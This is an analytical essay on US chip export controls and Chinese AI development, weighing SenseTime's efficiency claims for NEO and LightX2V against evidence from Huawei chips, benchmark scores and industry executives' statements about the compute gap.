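Each Ascend 950 in that system performs about 1 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, according to Huawei's figures. That is half as much as Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. Chinese companies have responded by linking more chips together. Hsiao (2026), in *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite*, describes this as a shift away from chasing single-chip performance. Linking chips can make up for their slower speed, but a buyer needs more of them and more equipment to connect them.

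Production limits make that harder. According to ijiwei (2025), the difficulties discussed at a SenseTime event in April 2025 included limited production of Chinese chips, too many incompatible types and low utilisation. Better software can help with the last two. In July 2026 Dong Longfei still said that computing power was in short supply, although he sells chips and has an interest in saying so. Alibaba's next accelerator, the Zhenwu V900, should be about three times as fast as its predecessor, but Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* that mass production won't begin until early 2027.

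Some developers have nevertheless gone further than SenseTime in training on Chinese chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, presented five models trained on them in June and found that a growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to Chinese chips too. Those phases usually need the most computing power, so this is stronger evidence for Xu's position than same-day support for a finished model.

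Another prominent example is weaker evidence of training on Chinese chips. The developer Zhipu said that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial and processed 62 trillion tokens before its release. Zhipu was describing inference, although Chen presents it as training. The trial does show that Chinese chips can serve a model on a very large scale.

Chinese chips have not ended developers' shortage of computing power. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). MiniMax was already working closely with Huawei to run its models on Ascend chips.

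## Efficiency as an answer to scarcity, and the effect on frontier models

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can try to need fewer. Xu Li has emphasized efficiency more since 2024, and SenseTime says two of its methods, NEO and LightX2V, make up for having less data or weaker chips. Either method could work well even if Xu wanted it for reasons unrelated to the export controls.

### From the scaling law to unit cost

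When SenseTime launched its SenseNova 5.0 model in April 2024, Xu said the company "remains guided by the Scaling Law", the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase parameters, training data and compute (SenseTime, 2024). By the March 2026 results call, one of his five priorities was to "push the unit cost of intelligence to its extreme" by continually making inference cheaper, according to SenseTime's transcript.

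The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Xu wants both more chips and more from each chip. At the 2024 launch, SenseTime was already advertising a device that cut inference costs by about 80 per cent. In his 2026 chairman's statement, Xu promised a new "Scaling Law" for models that both interpret and generate images, and SenseTime's capital spending in 2025 went mostly on computing infrastructure.

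His stated reasons for cutting costs are commercial. In the chairman's statement in SenseTime's 2025 annual report, he says he hopes to make cost-effectiveness the company's "most solid competitive barrier". In August 2026 SenseTime (2026) quoted him as saying that cheaper tokens would strengthen its pricing power and help it "move beyond pure price competition". SenseTime also plans to charge for completed tasks instead of tokens, which would let it keep whatever it saved on each task.

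The link to export controls is much weaker. The chairman's statement pairs lower unit costs with "domestic substitution" in a single priority. It also mentions chip process constraints, but Xu did not connect them with US restrictions on chipmaking tools. Some of the savings would not relieve a chip shortage. SenseTime counts more than 12 million yuan saved on electricity in the first half of 2026 towards a lower unit cost of intelligence, but a company with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would also want to save that money.

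SenseTime's token output has grown much faster than its hardware. In July 2026 it served 2.4 trillion tokens a day, about 22 times as many as a year earlier, while its computing capacity nearly doubled between August 2025 and August 2026. Tokens per unit of capacity therefore rose about elevenfold. Better software probably explains part of this, but SenseTime could also have moved chips from training to inference, or served more of its tokens from small models.

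### How NEO works and how it was tested

Most models that handle images join a vision encoder to a language model. Developers train the encoder separately on a very large number of captioned pictures. It turns an image into numbers, which a small connecting layer translates for the language model. NEO, which SenseTime developed with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, has no separate encoder. Two light layers turn each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and one network then processes image and text tokens together. A word can draw only on the tokens before it, as in an ordinary language model, while a patch can draw on every other patch in its image.

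NEO's developers built that network by adding new layers in front of Qwen3, a language model that Alibaba had released openly. At first they trained only the new layers, so that poor captions would not damage Qwen3's language ability, and later they trained everything together.

At the launch on 1 December 2025, SenseTime (2025) claimed that NEO needed a tenth of the data used by models of equal performance. By March 2026, SenseTime was claiming a tenth of the "data and computing power" in its results announcement, and Xu repeated this in the chairman's statement. According to the transcript, an unnamed spokesperson made the same claim on the call.

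The paper behind NEO supports the figure for data. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Words*, used about 390 million pairs of images and text, compared with more than 6 billion for the InternVL models, which would make it less than a fifteenth. Their main results compare data and test scores but not compute. They also built a conventional model from the same Qwen3 and a separately trained vision encoder, which makes for the fairest comparison. These are some of the scores for the larger models, where higher is better:

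| Test | NEO, 9 billion parameters | Conventional model on the same Qwen3 | InternVL3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 54.6 | 54.1 | 62.7 |
| MMStar (visual reasoning) | 62.4 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 83.1 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 88.6 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 60.9 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 77.7 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

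InternVL3 beat the larger NEO on all twelve tests that both took, although InternVL3's developers had also used reinforcement learning. SenseTime's claim that NEO matches InternVL3 on several tasks holds only for the smaller NEO, which has 2.2 billion parameters. It equalled or beat the small InternVL3 on five of the twelve tests.

NEO's advantage also shrank with size. The small version beat its conventional counterpart on nine of thirteen tests, the large version on only four. The researchers blamed the training data, noting that the larger NEO did no better than the smaller one on two tests of reading documents and infographics. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. But frontier models are far larger than either, and these results give no reason to expect the saving to carry over to them.

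*From Pixels to Words*, a May 2026 follow-up by Diao, Wang and colleagues, presented a model that came much closer to the best conventional ones. Its 9-billion-parameter version scored 68.1 on MMMU, against 69.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and beat Qwen3-VL on eight of nine tests of spatial reasoning. It remained well behind on long videos, scoring 46.4 against 58.0 on one test. The researchers attributed the remaining gap largely to the scale and quality of their training data. If they are right, closing the gap will take more data, and therefore more compute for training.

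Both teams used only 128 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The first team tuned part of NEO in CUDA, so its chips were probably Nvidia's. SenseTime's best-known efficiency result provides little evidence about whether the company can do without American hardware.

### What a tenfold saving is worth

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, at six operations per parameter per token. This would take about 209 days on 4,000 A100s running at 40 per cent of full speed. A method that reached the same quality with a tenth of the tokens would cut the time to 21 days.

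An American rival with 40,000 of the same chips would also need 21 days with the old method, so the better method would cancel out a tenfold disadvantage in hardware. If the rival adopted the better method too, it could train the model in about two days, or use all 21 days to train a much larger one, and would regain its tenfold advantage. SenseTime published NEO's design and released the models openly, so a rival could copy the design cheaply.

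NEO saves much less than nine-tenths of the computation needed for a complete model, because the tenfold reduction in data applies only to images and their captions. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the 8-billion-parameter version took roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If each of NEO's 390 million pairs contained 1,000 tokens, about as many as a one-megapixel image, the visual training added only about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Ten times as much visual data would have required 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. On these assumptions, NEO reduces the total by about 10 per cent. SenseTime avoided most of the remaining computation because Alibaba had already done it, but a company that wants its own frontier model cannot count on a competitor to supply the hardest part.

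### LightX2V and the claim to beat overseas chips

LightX2V is SenseTime's open-source software for running video models. These models typically start from random noise and remove it in steps, running the whole network at each step. In step distillation, engineers train a copy of the model to produce similar results in far fewer steps. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) uses a 50-step version of Alibaba's Wan model as the original, while the LightX2V versions of Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) take four steps. Cutting 50 steps to four removes 92 per cent of the passes through the network, though the copy may produce worse or less varied video.

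Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. Wan's 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 7 at 4 bits, so they fit on a smaller chip, and the chip has less to read from memory. LightX2V also uses sparse attention, which skips many of the comparisons between tokens. This saves a lot of computation, because a five-second video has nearly 100,000 tokens and so about 10 billion possible pairs. In a release about adapting its video models to Cambricon's chips, SenseTime credited low-bit numbers, sparse attention and compressed communication between chips with more than tripling performance.

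Xu goes further in his chairman's statement, saying that with LightX2V, SenseTime "outperformed overseas top chips on domestic hardware". Yang Fan made a similar claim on the call. But SenseTime's *Day 1*, released only a few months earlier, in late 2025, reports that Chinese chips were 15 per cent slower, producing 1.0625 seconds of video per second of running time, compared with 1.25 on international chips.

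Both statements could be true if SenseTime improved the software over the winter, compared different chips, or compared tuned Chinese chips with untuned foreign ones. Yang Fan also spoke of better cost-performance on the call, which gives some support to another reading, since a slower chip can offer better cost-performance if it is cheap enough. SenseTime named no chips in either comparison, so the later claim is not evidence that Chinese hardware is faster. Distillation and quantisation also speed up Nvidia chips, so they can make a Chinese chip good enough for a paying customer without closing the gap with Nvidia.

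### What Xu Li and Xu Bing have said about the gap

Xu Li gave no estimate of how the export controls had affected SenseTime's models or China's in his remarks on the March 2026 call, his chairman's statement for 2025 or his quoted comments in August 2026. These were all addressed to investors, and he may have been franker in interviews. He came closest on the call, when he said SenseTime's large models had progressed more slowly abroad than its computer-vision products because of foreign competitors, including American ones. He was explaining sales and did not say why the American models were stronger competition.

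The best-known SenseTime estimate comes from Xu Bing, who told Bloomberg in May 2024 that Asia had "like a 10 times gap" in computing resources compared with the US leaders (interview carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Chinese AI pioneer highlights local chipmakers’ rapid AI progress*, 2024). At a conference in Macao that month, he gave a similar figure for China as a whole and said investment could narrow the gap, according to Caixin's *Investment Key to China Closing AI Gap With U.S., SenseTime Executive Says* (2024).

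The forecast often attached to this estimate, that the gap would close in one to three years, appears only in the subheading of the Bloomberg story. In the interview, Xu Bing said it was unclear how far behind China was, and that some people estimated one year and others three. He predicted, without giving a date, that "in the long run, compute won't be a gap."

The gap in computing capacity between Chinese and US companies showed little sign of closing by 2025. Nair reports in *China AI Lag Widens on US Chip Sanctions, Developers Warn* that UBS analysts estimated that year's AI capital spending at about $57 billion for China's internet leaders and roughly ten times as much for their US peers. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, since prices differ and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But a tenfold gap in capacity will not narrow much while US companies spend ten times as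 much on new equipment.

### Franker accounts from other Chinese companies

Other executives have discussed the damage more openly. In a podcast interview in April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was perhaps two years behind the leading American developers and that the chip restrictions had affected Alibaba's cloud business. According to Nair, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap with the United States was probably widening. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave any Chinese company at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

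Lin also explained how a shortage of chips slows research. According to Business Today (2026), he said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to the next generation of models, while his own side was "stretched thin" and spent most of its resources on meeting customers' demands. SenseTime also has to choose between renting out its chips for income and using them for its own next model. Yang Fan said on the March call that outside customers had used about 40 per cent of the company's computing power in 2025, that their share was rising, and that utilisation was very high.

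Yan Junjie's remark is especially relevant to Xu's argument because he blamed limited computing power for M4's low mark even though MiniMax had worked hard on efficiency. According to Chi and Xu, Yan said that sparse attention left only about 0.2 percent of the data in the calculations and that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. I would not dismiss the admissions by the founders of Zhipu and MiniMax as excuses, although an executive may blame chips for a disappointing model. Both companies had just listed their shares in January 2026, so their founders had good reason to sound confident.

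### The case that the controls slow Chinese laboratories

The argument rests on the growing number of chips needed to train frontier models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs and cites estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. A company can get 25,000 chips by stockpiling or improvising, as several in China did, but it can't get a million that way. On this view, the controls matter more each year, and early Chinese successes are weak evidence against them.

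DeepSeek, the usual counterexample, had more hardware than its reputation suggests. Training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, worth about $5.6 million, but Allen notes that this covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other companies in China had as many chips as DeepSeek's parent when it built its data centres. Chan and Wang (2025) note in *Leashing Chinese AI Needs Smart Chip Controls* that Tencent and Baidu, which are far larger, have also described compute as a major bottleneck.

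Chinese chips also slow developers down. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, said that using them added three months to the development of its models, the South China Morning Post reported in 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, practitioners described Huawei's accelerators as roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that frontier training in China still relies largely on chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which companies reach through partners abroad. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access threatens that route.

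### The case that they speed up substitution

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that Biren's revenue tripled in 2025 and that Enflame's rose almost sixteenfold in the first quarter of 2026, from a low base. More customers mean more engineers fixing the software. iFlytek said it had raised the training efficiency of Huawei's Ascend 910B from 25 to 73 per cent of an Nvidia A800's within months.

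Chinese developers now train large models on Chinese chips. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to train a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time, and that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. DeepSeek designed its v4 model partly for inference on Ascend, according to SemiAnalysis. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency methods that Chinese laboratories have since released to everyone.

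This is strong evidence that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's, but weaker evidence that US export controls are the cause. Beijing has itself restricted imports of Nvidia chips, and it wanted a domestic chip industry before the 2022 controls. Hugging Face describes the connection between the controls and faster Chinese production as a correlation. Still, it is hard to believe that Meituan would have taken the trouble to train on 50,000 Chinese accelerators if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely.

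The two cases are compatible, since the controls can slow current Chinese models while strengthening the industry that will supply later ones. In August 2026, Fudan University acknowledged in its introduction to an interview on US-China competition in AI that Chinese models "still trail the most advanced American systems". Substitution has clearly not eliminated the American lead. The lead is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese models, but American companies would probably have led without any controls because they spend much more.

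### Where SenseTime stands

SenseTime describes its own position much more favourably. In August 2026 it said that its new models had matched or beaten leading international ones, including Gemini and GPT, on several core benchmarks. In its 2025 annual report it claimed to have beaten Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 in tests of searching and reasoning with images, and to have ranked among the leaders in China on the SuperCLUE language ranking in December 2025. These results come from selected tests, some in specialities such as spatial reasoning, and a company can be first in a speciality without having a frontier model.

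SenseTime's technical papers make more modest comparisons. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 35.0 on a test of whether generating images helps a model to reason, well ahead of the similar open models BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Ovis-U1. *NEO-unify* also claims better performance than BAGEL, a ByteDance model, with fewer training tokens. Beating BAGEL is a respectable research result, but it does not show that SenseTime's models are close to the best American ones.

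SenseTime is also a small part of China's computing base. Its 48,000 petaFLOPS in August 2026 were less than 2 per cent of the 2.59 million that Chi and Xu give for the whole country at the end of September, if both figures use the same precision. When SenseTime's researchers report trailing a leading model, it is often Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Alibaba has worked under the same chip rules, so those rules alone cannot explain why SenseTime is behind, though Alibaba is not on the Entity List and has far more money.
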